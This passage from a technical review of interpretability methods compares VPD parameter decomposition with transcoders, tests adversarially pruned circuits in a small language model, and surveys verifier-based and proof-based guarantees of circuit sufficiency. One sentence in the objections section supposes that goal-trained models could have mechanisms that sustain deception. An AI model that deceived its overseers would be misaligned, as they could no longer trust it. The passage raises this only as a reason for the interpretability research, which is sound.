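| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders have lower loss than VPD when the test matches their training. Those trained on the original activations reached a loss of 0.23 with 16 active units per layer and 0.18 with 32, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. They often fail badly in a different setting, and cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern. Bushnaq's team concludes that transcoders trained on activations that contain earlier errors learn to compensate for those errors, so they no longer imitate the MLPs they replace. The team attributes VPD's somewhat higher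 loss to its not compensating for errors.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversary. VPD keeps the model's architecture and uses pieces that add up to the model's weights, so it is much less able to learn a different function. It also trains on random masks over random subsets of matrices, which resemble the different test settings. Either of these features could explain the stable results without any adversary, and the comparison doesn't include the decomposition that the team trained without one.

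The team also checked for feature splitting, where a larger version of a method divides the units of a smaller version into several. They matched units by the direction each unit writes in. When per-layer transcoders grew eightfold, 57% of the smaller version's units had more than one match in the larger version. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% after the same growth. This comparison is also between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary. The SPD paper had already reported little splitting without an adversary, though only in toy networks.

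*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) adds to the doubts about transcoders. In an artificial network that computes its answer in several steps, cross-layer transcoders produced the right output but replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual penalties for using many units encouraged this, because the shortcuts use fewer units. VPD has similar penalties, so it depends on its reconstruction losses to rule out such shortcuts.

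### Objections to parameter decomposition

One objection is that VPD only works for mechanisms the model uses rarely. The mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as those that sustain a deception or steer a plan, might be active on a large share of tokens once a model has been trained to act on goals. The VPD team replied that the method can find mechanisms that are almost always on. In one attention layer, a single query piece and a single key piece account for the general tendency to attend to the previous token, and both are important nearly everywhere. The team conceded that many circuits in the same layer would be hard to tell apart if they were all active on every token. In theory, VPD should separate any two circuits that are not perfectly correlated, since doing so lowers the loss, but the team does not know how close it can get to this limit in practice.

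In an older dispute about SPD, one critic argued that because the pieces must add up to the original matrix, the method can find at most as many useful pieces as the matrix has rows or columns (whichever is larger), and will otherwise return the matrix undivided. That would be a serious limitation, because networks are thought to pack more computations into a layer than it has neurons. SPD's developers replied that the nonlinear steps after a matrix favor dividing it further, and that a preliminary decomposition of a small language model had produced more live pieces than the supposed maximum. The critic also noted that SPD had left the output matrix of one toy network undivided. The developers considered this the correct answer for that network, but agreed that it was a worse test case than they had hoped.

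The 24 matrices that VPD decomposes have a combined rank of up to 18,432, and the decomposition has 9,972 live pieces, so on average there are fewer live pieces than dimensions. The published totals don't show whether any individual matrix has more.

### Applications since May 2026

If the pieces correspond to real mechanisms, changing one of them should have a predictable effect. The original paper changed what a single piece writes so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. In a later experiment at Goodfire, the experimenter tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German without harming its English. Rescaling 16 pieces at first also damaged French, Spanish and Italian, because most of the 16 concerned foreign languages in general, according to labels written by another language model. Rescaling only the piece labelled as German worked better. It needed about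 4 tokens of German text, compared with 32 for LoRA, a standard method that fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices. It also left French and Spanish almost untouched, though not Italian.

The comparison favors VPD because finding and labeling the German piece had already used plenty of German text. A reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well, and the reply was that it has no equivalent edit to compare. The best solution also gave the German piece a negative mask, which reversed its effect. VPD's training covers only masks between 0 and 1, so the adversary had never tested an edit like this.

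Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that decomposition requires. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask. One large, undivided component handles all other data. They report that the method recovers reproducible and faithful circuits in small transformers trained on the Pile, and they used it to extract a submodel that handles only CSS, the language used to style web pages.

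The least favorable results come from outside the group. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they showed a language model four passages on which a piece was active and one taken from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 20%. VPD scored 37% on GPT-2 small, 20% on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Their own method, which ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. They also deleted the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured how far the effect was confined to that feature. Deleting VPD's pieces this way was no more precise than deleting random ones.

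Cao and colleagues suspect that the training signal gets lost as it passes back from the final output through many layers. When they added a loss that compares the output of the matrix itself, VPD's scores rose on all three models, but only to 43%, 25% and 24%. Tuning may account for some of the remaining shortfall. They gave the importance term the same weight on all three models, although it usually needs adjusting for each new model, according to the VPD paper. But VPD stayed near chance on the larger models when they counted a piece as active only above a higher threshold, and adjusting the penalty automatically did not change their conclusions.

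These experiments measure whether pieces are interpretable and useful for editing, but a piece could be neither and still be faithful under the worst masks. They also provide little evidence about the adversary in particular. Removing VPD's masking losses had mixed effects, but Cao and colleagues removed the random and adversarial losses together. When they added a masking loss to a transcoder-based method, most scores got worse, but that loss used only random masks because the adversarial version would have required a different architecture. The only published run so far that removes just the adversary is the one on the 67-million-parameter model.

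## What adversarial pruning does to a traced circuit

VPD's training changes the pieces and their predicted importances together, which makes it hard to tell what the adversary improves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also uses an adversary in a simpler setting, where the pieces are already trained and stay fixed, and an optimizer only chooses which of them to keep for one prediction on one prompt. The optimizer can't build new pieces that happen to cancel, which removes one reason for using an adversary. To test whether an adversary still helps, Bushnaq's team ran the pruning on the same prompts with and without one.

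### Pruning for one prediction

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Explaining everything the model predicts on this text would take hundreds of pieces. The pruning method looks for the few that matter for "her":

1. Run the trained importance predictor on the prompt. The pieces with an importance above zero at a given position are active there.
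2. Give each active piece a new importance, starting from the old one. All other pieces stay at zero.
3. Adjust the new importances by gradient descent to raise the probability of "her" while paying a penalty for total importance.
4. Keep the pieces whose importance is still above zero.

The team tried three ways of masking the remaining pieces in step 3. The first uses the importances themselves as masks, the second draws random masks, and the third gives equal weight to random masks and to masks chosen by an adversary.

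The table shows the probability of "her" when each set of pieces is tested with each kind of mask.

| Masks used for pruning | Pieces kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

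The six pieces look more than sufficient under random masks, which even raise the probability of "her", so a test that used only such masks would have passed this explanation. The adversary's effect is clearer in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0.35 for "her" in the full model. The adversary lowers them to −0.23 with 150 pieces protected, and to below −7.6 with only the six protected.

### What the six pieces do and leave out

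Four of the six pieces carry the information that the subject is female. Two in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and two in the last layer's attention move the result to the position of "lost". The other two pieces, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

These pieces do matter in the full model. They are almost the same set as the most influential pieces on the two strongest routes in the 150-piece graph. Removing one of them, an attention output piece in the last layer, changed the full model's top prediction to "his". The six pieces also produce "her" on "The lady lost her crown", with a probability of 0.895 when the importances are used as masks but only 0.275 with random masks.

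Pruning "The prince lost his crown" without an adversary also leaves six pieces. Four of them carry gender, and they respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. With only those six pieces, the model predicts "his" even on the princess prompt. The team takes this as a sign that "his" is the default unless something marks the subject as female.

According to Bushnaq's team, the six pieces lack a way to suppress computations that favor other words. When the pieces that favor another word and the pieces that suppress it are all removed, the effects can cancel, as in the +5 and −5 example. But the adversary can keep the pieces that favor the word and remove only those that suppress it.

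The six pieces also include no query or key pieces, which determine the tokens an attention layer attends to. In the 150-piece graph, "lost" attends to "princess" because the layer tends to attend to the previous token. With every query and key piece removed, the attention scores should all be zero, so "lost" would attend equally to all three words. The small graph still works because the only value piece it keeps is at "princess". Drori found the same substitution of uniform attention for the original pattern in a pruned pronoun circuit.

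### Pruned graphs that outscore the model

Both the six-piece graph and the 150-piece graph give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and the 150-piece graph overshoots more, with a probability of 1.000. If we group all other words into one outcome, the KL divergence from the full model is 0.32 for the six pieces and at least 2.5 for the 150. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats such overshooting as further evidence that graphs pruned without an adversary are unfaithful, but it doesn't show that the six-piece graph is less faithful than the 150-piece one.

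The overshoot comes from using the task loss, which is 0.53 for the full model and 0.11 for the six-piece graph, so the optimizer reduces the loss by departing from the model. The paper's appendix also describes a loss that would penalize the overshoot by comparing the whole output distribution at that position with the original model's. The published examples use the simpler task loss.

Adversarial masks limit the problem because the adversary can keep every active piece, which roughly reproduces the full model. The worst-case probability therefore cannot be much above the full model's 0.586, however strongly the kept pieces favor "her". The full model's probability is also a better yardstick for the 0.443 in the table, which is 76% of it. Similarly, on the prince prompt, the full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and the adversary lowers it to 0.383, or 75% of that, when the graph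 keeps 160 pieces.

### The closing bracket

The second example is the prompt `< u , v >`. After "v", the full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Pruning keeps 14 pieces without an adversary and 158 with one. The 14 pieces predict the bracket correctly when the importances serve as masks, but fail completely under attack.

That failure alone might only mean that the attack is too strong, so Bushnaq's team also ran a test that does not depend on the adversary. They removed the second layer's attention output pieces at "v" from the full model, and the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the corresponding pieces from the 158-piece graph. The probability was 0.021 with adversarial masks on the discarded pieces, but stayed at about 1.000 with the importances as masks.

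Removing those pieces from the full model is stronger evidence than the scores under attack, because it involves no pruning and no optimizer. It shows that the model depends on them for this prediction. Using the importances as masks would wrongly suggest that they don't matter, while adversarial masks show that they do. Both results come from the same 158-piece graph, so the error lies in how the test treats the discarded pieces. Once all of those are gone, little competes with the closing bracket, and the rest of the graph can predict it without the second layer's attention.

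The route that the team traces through the 14-piece graph also bypasses the second layer's attention, without which the full model fails. It runs from the opening bracket through the first layer's MLP and the third layer's attention to the later MLPs. In the 158-piece graph, the second layer's attention brings information about the opening bracket to "v". This helps trigger a query for an opening bracket in the third layer, so the two attention layers work partly in series.

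The two most influential pieces of the 14-piece graph are in the MLPs of the last two layers. Removing them one at a time lowers the full model's probability to 0.158 and 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. These removals also confirm that the graph identifies real parts of the computation, though it doesn't include all the parts the model needs.

The agreement between 0.015 and 0.021 is limited evidence because an adversary tends to push the probability towards zero whenever a graph lacks something, so two low numbers can easily agree. The paper also does not give the 158-piece graph's probability under attack before the removal, so the size of the drop is unknown.

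A better test would remove pieces that the full model hardly needs. The last layer's attention is a candidate because removing all but one of its output pieces lowers the full model's probability only to 0.498. If the same removal made the attacked graph collapse, the adversary would be making those pieces look more important than they are. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

Removing a whole layer's attention output may also disrupt the model in ways largely unrelated to brackets. After the second-layer removal, the most likely next token was the end-of-document marker, at 5.6%. The same removal in the third layer had a more specific effect, lowering the probability of the correct closing bracket to 2% but raising that of a round closing bracket from 7.9% to 27.9%. The model apparently lost information about which type of bracket was open while retaining the information that a bracket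 was open.

### How strong the adversary was

The adversary took only four steps, with a learning rate of 1. A source can cross its whole range in one step at that rate, so the search is coarse. The case against the six pieces still holds, because one damaging set of masks is enough to refute the claim that the rest can be removed in any combination. But the coarse search weakens the case for the 150, because the team used the same four-step attack to prune the graph and to test it. The 0.443 is therefore only the worst result found by an attack the graph was pruned to withstand, and a longer search would probably find something worse.

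The opposite concern is that the attack was too specific. VPD trains on many passages, which keeps the adversary from exploiting interference noise, the small contributions from pieces the model isn't really using. When the attack targets a single prompt, the adversary can exploit that noise.

Bushnaq's team therefore let the adversary control only the pieces that were active on the prompt. All other pieces and the remainder of each weight matrix got random masks. If each position has the average of 205 active pieces, the three words up to "lost" have about 600 out of about 117,000, counting each piece once per position. The restriction therefore removes more than 99% of the pieces from the adversary's control.

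This restriction should prevent most of the noise from adding up, but the active pieces can still add noise. A piece counts as active if the model needs it for any prediction on the prompt, even if it contributes only noise to the prediction of "her". The restriction also relies on the importance predictor. If the predictor wrongly gives a necessary piece zero importance, only random masks can reveal the mistake.

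The paper does not report applying the masks that destroyed "her" to other sentences with the same structure, such as "The queen lost her crown". If the masks destroyed the prediction there too, noise particular to one prompt would be an unlikely explanation.

### Whether all 150 pieces belong to the mechanism

The team argues that all 150 pieces probably play some role, because otherwise the optimizer would have removed them. But pruning can leave unnecessary parts behind. Gao and colleagues report that they had to remove by hand a few nodes that their own algorithm had left in, though these had a negligible effect on the loss.

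The penalty that Bushnaq's team used could plausibly leave dispensable pieces in the circuit, because it only weakly pushes down an importance that starts at 1. It raises each importance to the power 0.3, so lowering an importance from 1 to 0.5 reduces the penalty by only 0.19, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 reduces the penalty by 0.81.

A piece can also be necessary without carrying any information about the answer. In the bracket graph, one attention output piece in the last layer acts like a constant offset. Removing it from the full model destroys the prediction, probably because later computations rely on it to keep activations at their usual size. Other pieces may be in the graph because they suppress competing words. Still others may be there because the adversary could exploit them if the optimizer left them out, and only these would be artefacts of the test.

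The overlap between prompts is mildly encouraging. Of the 150 pieces in the princess graph, 95 also appear at the same positions in the prince graph, whereas two random selections of this size from the same 600 pieces would share about 40. The shared pieces include those that respond to the verb but, as one would expect, not those that carry femaleness. However, the two prompts are identical up to "lost" except for one word, so they would share much of the noise too.

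Both the adversary and a weaker importance penalty helped the princess graph grow from 6 pieces to 150. The team gave the penalty a weight of 1.0 without the adversary and 0.09 with it, and a lower weight keeps more pieces. In the bracket example the weights were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, and the graph still grew elevenfold. Testing a 150-piece graph pruned without an adversary would show whether the larger graph resists attack because it contains the right pieces, or mainly because it leaves the adversary fewer pieces to change.

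### What a larger graph costs the reader

Six pieces have 15 possible pairwise connections, while 150 have 11,175. The team follows only the two strongest routes through the 150-piece graph, and these contain almost the same pieces as the six-piece graph. So for this prompt, the adversary mostly changed what the team could claim about those pieces, which are enough to produce the answer but don't fully explain how the model produces it.

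The larger graph helps more in the bracket example. The team describes about 60 of the graph's attention pieces one by one, including one it found hard to interpret. Through that work, the team found the two attention steps in series, which a reader of the 14-piece graph would have missed.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) prunes graphs of transcoder units. It treats graphs of up to 200 units as interpretable and says that people understand them less well at 400 or more. By that standard, graphs of 150 to 160 pieces are readable. But these prompts have only three or four tokens before the prediction, and a paragraph of ordinary text would probably need far more pieces.

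Another approach is to change the model so that its circuits become smaller. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) repeatedly cuts the weakest edges and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the original output through the remaining edges. The resulting circuits are small enough for researchers to test every subset. Their median KL divergence from the original model is 0.215, and they predict its failures better than circuits of the same size taken from the unchanged model. However, training the adapter may also change how the model computes the answer, in which case these tests would apply to the adapted model, not the original.

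### The claim about earlier circuits

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq's team doubts the subnetworks that most other methods find, and is most critical of methods that learn masks and then use them directly as the ablation. These methods never test what happens when a discarded part is only partly removed, so the team thinks their masks are very unlikely to withstand an attack, and therefore that their subnetworks are unlikely to be faithful.

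The paper's direct evidence comes from a few short prompts, one 67-million-parameter model and the team's own pieces. Pruning on one prompt is also unusually permissive, because the optimizer can adjust hundreds of importances to produce a single word. Most earlier methods need one set of masks to work on many prompts, and they often remove whole heads or neurons, which gives an adversary fewer combinations to exploit.

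Drori's experiments partly fill this gap because they used learned masks on individual nodes over many prompts and still produced circuits that behaved differently from the model. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning does not directly optimize the task loss, but adds that someone should check this. The claim therefore has better support for learned masks than for methods that rank components by their estimated effects.

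Whatever the search method, a model may have two circuits with little overlap that both nearly preserve its performance on a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this strong circuit non-uniqueness. In that case, a researcher cannot tell from a good score which circuit the model uses, or whether it uses both.

Some earlier papers claim only that a circuit is sufficient under a particular ablation. That claim can still be true if the circuit fails an adversarial test. The six pronoun pieces, for example, produce "her" when everything else is removed. Failing the test would refute the further claim that the discarded parts are irrelevant.

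Gao and colleagues have released the weights and pruned circuits of all their sparse models, so other researchers could attack those circuits directly. Because each circuit covers a whole task, the adversary could use one set of masks for all the task's prompts, which would make it much harder to exploit noise in any single prompt.

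## Proving sufficiency for every allowed replacement

When an attack on an explanation fails, a stronger one might still succeed, so adversarial search gives only a lower bound on the worst error. A proof gives an upper bound on the error that any permitted replacement can cause. So far, researchers have proved useful upper bounds only for small networks and for single layers of larger ones. Elsewhere they use adversarial search instead.

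### Sufficient input features

Researchers first worked on this problem for explanations that name input features, such as pixels or words. A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the prediction. If those features keep their actual values, no permitted change to the others alters the predicted class. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three versions by what they permit:

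- In the baseline version, the other features take one fixed set of values, such as black for every pixel.
- In the probabilistic version, the other features take random values, and the prediction has to survive with at least a chosen probability.
- In the robust version, the prediction has to survive every combination of values within a given range.

For the robust version, let $S$ be the chosen set and $x$ the input. The requirement is

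$$\arg\max_j f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$.

Suppose a model approves a loan if the following score is positive:

$$\text{income} + 2 \times \text{savings} - 2 \times \text{debt} - 0.5$$

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the applicant has a 1 on all three, so the score is 0.5 and the model approves. Someone claims that income alone is sufficient for approval. With savings and debt at a baseline of 0, the score is still 0.5, so the claim passes. With random savings and debt, the model approves 72% of the time. With savings at 0 and debt at 1, the score is −1.5 and the model rejects, so the claim fails in the worst case.

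Income and savings together are a robust sufficient reason. With both at 1, the score is 2.5 minus twice the debt, which is never below 0.5. This calculation covers every possible value of debt, which sampling cannot do.

Whether a set of features passes depends on the permitted range. If each feature may move by at most 0.12, the lowest possible score with income fixed is 0.26, so income alone passes. But the score stays positive, at 0.14 or more, even if all three features may move, so the empty set is also a sufficient reason in that range.

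### Attacking the features left out

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, used worst-case changes to score explanations of image and text classifiers. They objected that fixed baselines are biased because setting pixels to black changes bright ones a lot and dark ones hardly at all. An explanation can therefore leave out a dark-colored dog and still score well.

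Their alternative keeps the chosen features fixed and looks for the smallest change to the others that alters the predicted class:

$$\epsilon^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } f(x + \delta) \ne f(x) \text{ and } \delta_S = 0$$

A larger $\epsilon^*$ means a better explanation. In the loan example, if only income is fixed, lowering savings by just over 0.25 changes the decision. If income and savings are both fixed, no change to debt can change it.

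Computing $\epsilon^*$ exactly is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent. The attack finds a change that alters the prediction, but a smaller one may exist, so an explanation can look more robust than it is. A verifier would instead give a distance within which no change can alter the prediction, which can underestimate robustness. Hsieh and colleagues decided against verifiers because they were too slow and often gave much looser estimates.

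They also built explanations to maximize this score, adding one feature at a time. To avoid missing features that matter only in combination, they estimated how much each feature helps when it is added along with random groups of other features. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their explanations scored 98.0, compared with 93.2 for the best existing method and 64.4 for a random ranking. This lead is unsurprising, since they optimized this score. A test that gives the removed pixels random values provides better evidence, and on it their explanations scored 270.8, compared with 228.6 for the next best method.

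The explanations also included black pixels that matter because they are black. If someone fills in the upper left of a 7, it starts to look like a 9, so the model's answer depends on that area staying black. A test that removes pixels by turning them black can't detect this because it leaves those pixels unchanged.

### Training a model to name its own sufficient features

Finding the smallest robust set is hard because there are many candidate sets, and checking each one means covering every permitted value of the remaining features. Bassan and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), the baseline version of this problem is NP-complete. The robust version belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. Even approximating the size of the smallest set is hard.

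They therefore train the network to output a sufficient set along with its prediction:

1. Run the network on the input. It returns a prediction and a number from 0 to 1 for each feature. Keep the features with a number of at least 0.5.
2. Replace the other features with a fixed baseline, with random values, or with values chosen by projected gradient descent. In the last case, each pixel value may change by at most 0.12.
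3. Run the network again. Penalize any change in the prediction, the size of the set, and errors in the original prediction.

The next table shows how many features the networks kept, how often the prediction stayed the same under the type of masking used in training, and how accuracy changed compared with an ordinary network. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain photographs, IMDB contains film reviews, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences for judging whether one follows from the other.

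| Task | Masking | Features kept | Prediction survives | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fixed baseline | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| MNIST | Worst-case | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | Worst-case | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
| IMDB | Fixed baseline | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
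| IMDB | Random | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |
| SNLI | Fixed baseline | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 |
| SNLI | Random | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 |

On ImageNet, methods that explain an ordinary network after training took two to four and a half minutes per image, while the network trained to produce its own set did so almost instantly. One of these slower methods preserved the prediction for 90.9% of images but kept 79% of the pixels. Another preserved it for 77.3% of images and kept only 0.15% of the pixels.

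Worst-case masking on MNIST led to much smaller sets than a fixed black baseline, which seems odd because the worst case should be the strictest test. Bassan and colleagues suggest that a fixed baseline pushes the network further towards unnatural images, but the attack's narrow range is a simpler explanation. On the usual scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.12 leaves the digit clearly visible, whereas the black baseline erases everything outside the set. Training against such an attack also tends to make a network robust to small changes in any pixel. As in the loan example, if a prediction survives small changes to every feature, no feature needs to be held fixed. Testing the empty set would show how much the chosen pixels contribute.

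Random masking erases most of the digit, yet the network kept only about 5 of the 784 pixels, which can hardly show a digit. Since the same network chooses the pixels and makes the prediction, it may have learned to encode the digit in its choice of pixels.

The 99.28% for worst-case masking is also only the share of images on which the attack failed. A stronger attack could lower it, so it isn't a guarantee.

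### How a verifier covers a continuous range

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a condition on the output holds for every input in a given region. The simplest approach calculates the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, as in the calculation for debt above. These ranges can be too wide because the calculation doesn't account for how units depend on each other.

Suppose a circuit discards two neurons that output ReLU($t$) and ReLU($-t$), where $t$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The model adds their outputs, and the researcher allows an error of 1.2. Each output can be as high as 1, so adding the two maximums gives a bound of 2, and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the range at zero. In each half, one of the neurons always outputs 0, so the total is at most 1. This is within the allowed error, so the proof now covers every value of $t$.

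Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases to check. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so verifiers combine case splitting with approximate bounds and sometimes run out of time.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan apply this technology to circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They join the circuit to a copy of the full model and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. This gives two kinds of guarantee.

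Input robustness requires the outputs of the circuit and the model to agree, within a tolerance $\delta$, for every input close to a few chosen images. Both receive the same input, and the discarded components stay at a fixed value such as zero.

For patching robustness, the circuit runs on one fixed image $x$. A copy of the full model runs on a second image $z$, and its activations replace those of the circuit's discarded components. The requirement is

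$$\left|\, f_C\big(x \mid \bar C = h(z)\big) - f(x) \,\right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every permitted } z$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit's output, $\bar C$ is the set of discarded components and $h(z)$ is their activations on $z$. Unlike the sampling of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, a verifier bounds the maximum error, and the definition counts only patches that some permitted image actually produces.

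To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components from the last layer to the first. They remove a component only if the verifier can prove that the condition still holds.

### Certified circuits in image networks

They tested four small vision networks, including one that reads runway images to steer a taxiing aircraft. The largest has 72 components. For comparison, they ran the same removal procedure without a verifier, checking agreement on only three images. The table gives the average circuit sizes for input robustness and the share of circuits from this comparison that the verifier then found robust.

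| Network | Components | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each to find, but most of them failed on some input close to the images used to find them. Keeping about one to three more components was enough for a guarantee. However, three images are a weak test, and a fairer comparison would use circuits built to withstand a gradient attack in the same region. Building those would take much less computation than a proof and might remove most of the failures.

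The guarantees cover very small regions. For MNIST, each pixel value could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues widened this to 0.05, the certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, which is too large to explain much, and finding it took 28 minutes.

The results also depend on what counts as agreement. In the MNIST figures, the correct digit's logit can differ from the original by up to 2. The share of sampled circuits that are robust is 73% if the correct digit must keep half its original lead over the runner-up, but 6% if every logit must stay within 4 of its original value.

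Between 33% and 63% of the comparison circuits from zero and mean ablation were robust to patching, depending on the network. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which happened in 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. Finding a certified circuit took between 3 and 90 minutes.

On MNIST, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. They were smaller because the patches came from images almost identical to the one under study, so every discarded neuron kept nearly its original value. This outweighed the stricter requirement that a circuit pass for every allowed patch. When the researchers halved the range of allowed changes to the image, the certified circuit shrank to 11.3 neurons. With a range of zero, each patch would equal the original activation and even an empty circuit would pass.

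So the guarantee covers small disturbances to the discarded neurons. It doesn't establish that the circuit would work with activations from an unrelated image, which is what resample ablation tests. To cover that case, the permitted images would have to include other digits, which would make the proof much harder.

### Proofs and cancelling components

A proof that covers every patch can also help with cancellation. A procedure that removes one component at a time under zero ablation would keep the +5 and −5 components from the earlier example, because it never removes both together.

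Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the condition is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. A condition that requires agreement for all permitted inputs and patches is monotonic under two assumptions. The permitted patches must include the activations from the permitted inputs, and patches for different components must be free to come from different inputs. Restoring a discarded component then only gives it another permitted value, which the smaller circuit's proof already covers. In their experiments, however, all the patches in a run come from one image, so the second assumption may not hold. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* similarly requires that every larger set containing the important components should also work.

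Monotonicity also allows a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. The researchers look for small groups of components whose removal from the full model is enough to break its agreement with the original. Any valid circuit must keep at least one member of each such group. On MNIST, they searched the 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, using 14 verifiers in parallel. In some runs, the circuit from the simpler procedure matched the lower bound, so no smaller circuit could have passed.

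*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. Such a circuit could still fail under a bad patch.

### Bounds for single layers of language models

Language models are too large for these verifiers to handle whole, so in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, mainly in GPT-2. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the part of the model it stands in for when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. For each layer, they collect the activations that the changed sentences produce and verify the bound over the whole region between them.

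An attack finds a lower bound on the largest error and a verifier finds an upper bound, so the true value lies between them. For the autoencoder in layer 1, the certified error in any coordinate is typically below 1. That is not negligible, since the synonyms can change the model's activations by a similar amount. Both bounds rise in later layers, so the larger errors there are not just the result of a loose proof.

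Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned the layer 6 autoencoder to reduce the range of errors the verifier has to allow for. This lowered the certified bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20 under the permitted changes. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction for 21% of single-word synonym swaps.

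A guarantee for the whole model would require each layer's verified region to contain every possible output of the previous layer. At layer 6, the region was still about five times too small. Even with that gap closed, the proof would show only that the substitutes match the model's layers. Showing that a few of the substitutes' features are sufficient would require a further proof.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

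The guarantees described so far cover inputs near a chosen example. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead prove how accurate a model is over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 copies of a tiny transformer, with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

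The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which cases can be skipped or grouped. The proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that hurt accuracy most, a step Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". The resulting lower bound on accuracy is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only weakens the bound.

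The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence.

The first shortcut works because an attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful one repeated. To cover the sequence 3, 17, 40, 9, the proof can therefore check simpler sequences such as 3, 3, 40, 9 and 17, 17, 40, 9. It needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

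The second shortcut depends more on the explanation. Since small numbers get very little attention, the proof can group all those well below the maximum and assume the most harmful one. It also bounds different parts of the model separately instead of checking every combination. To save further work, some proofs replace a few of the model's matrices with simpler approximations and add a worst-case allowance for the error.

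| Proof | Estimated operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped, parts bounded separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two matrices simplified as well | 2 million | 28.3% |

Simplifying the two matrices saves little computation, because the last proof, like the one above it, still requires multiplying out the matrices that determine what the head copies. The computation required for the two proofs therefore grows at the same rate with model size.

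Bounding parts separately can lose information about cancellation. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 (at $y = 0$) and −10 (at $y = 10$), so the proof can only guarantee a total of at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the proven accuracy in the third row falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

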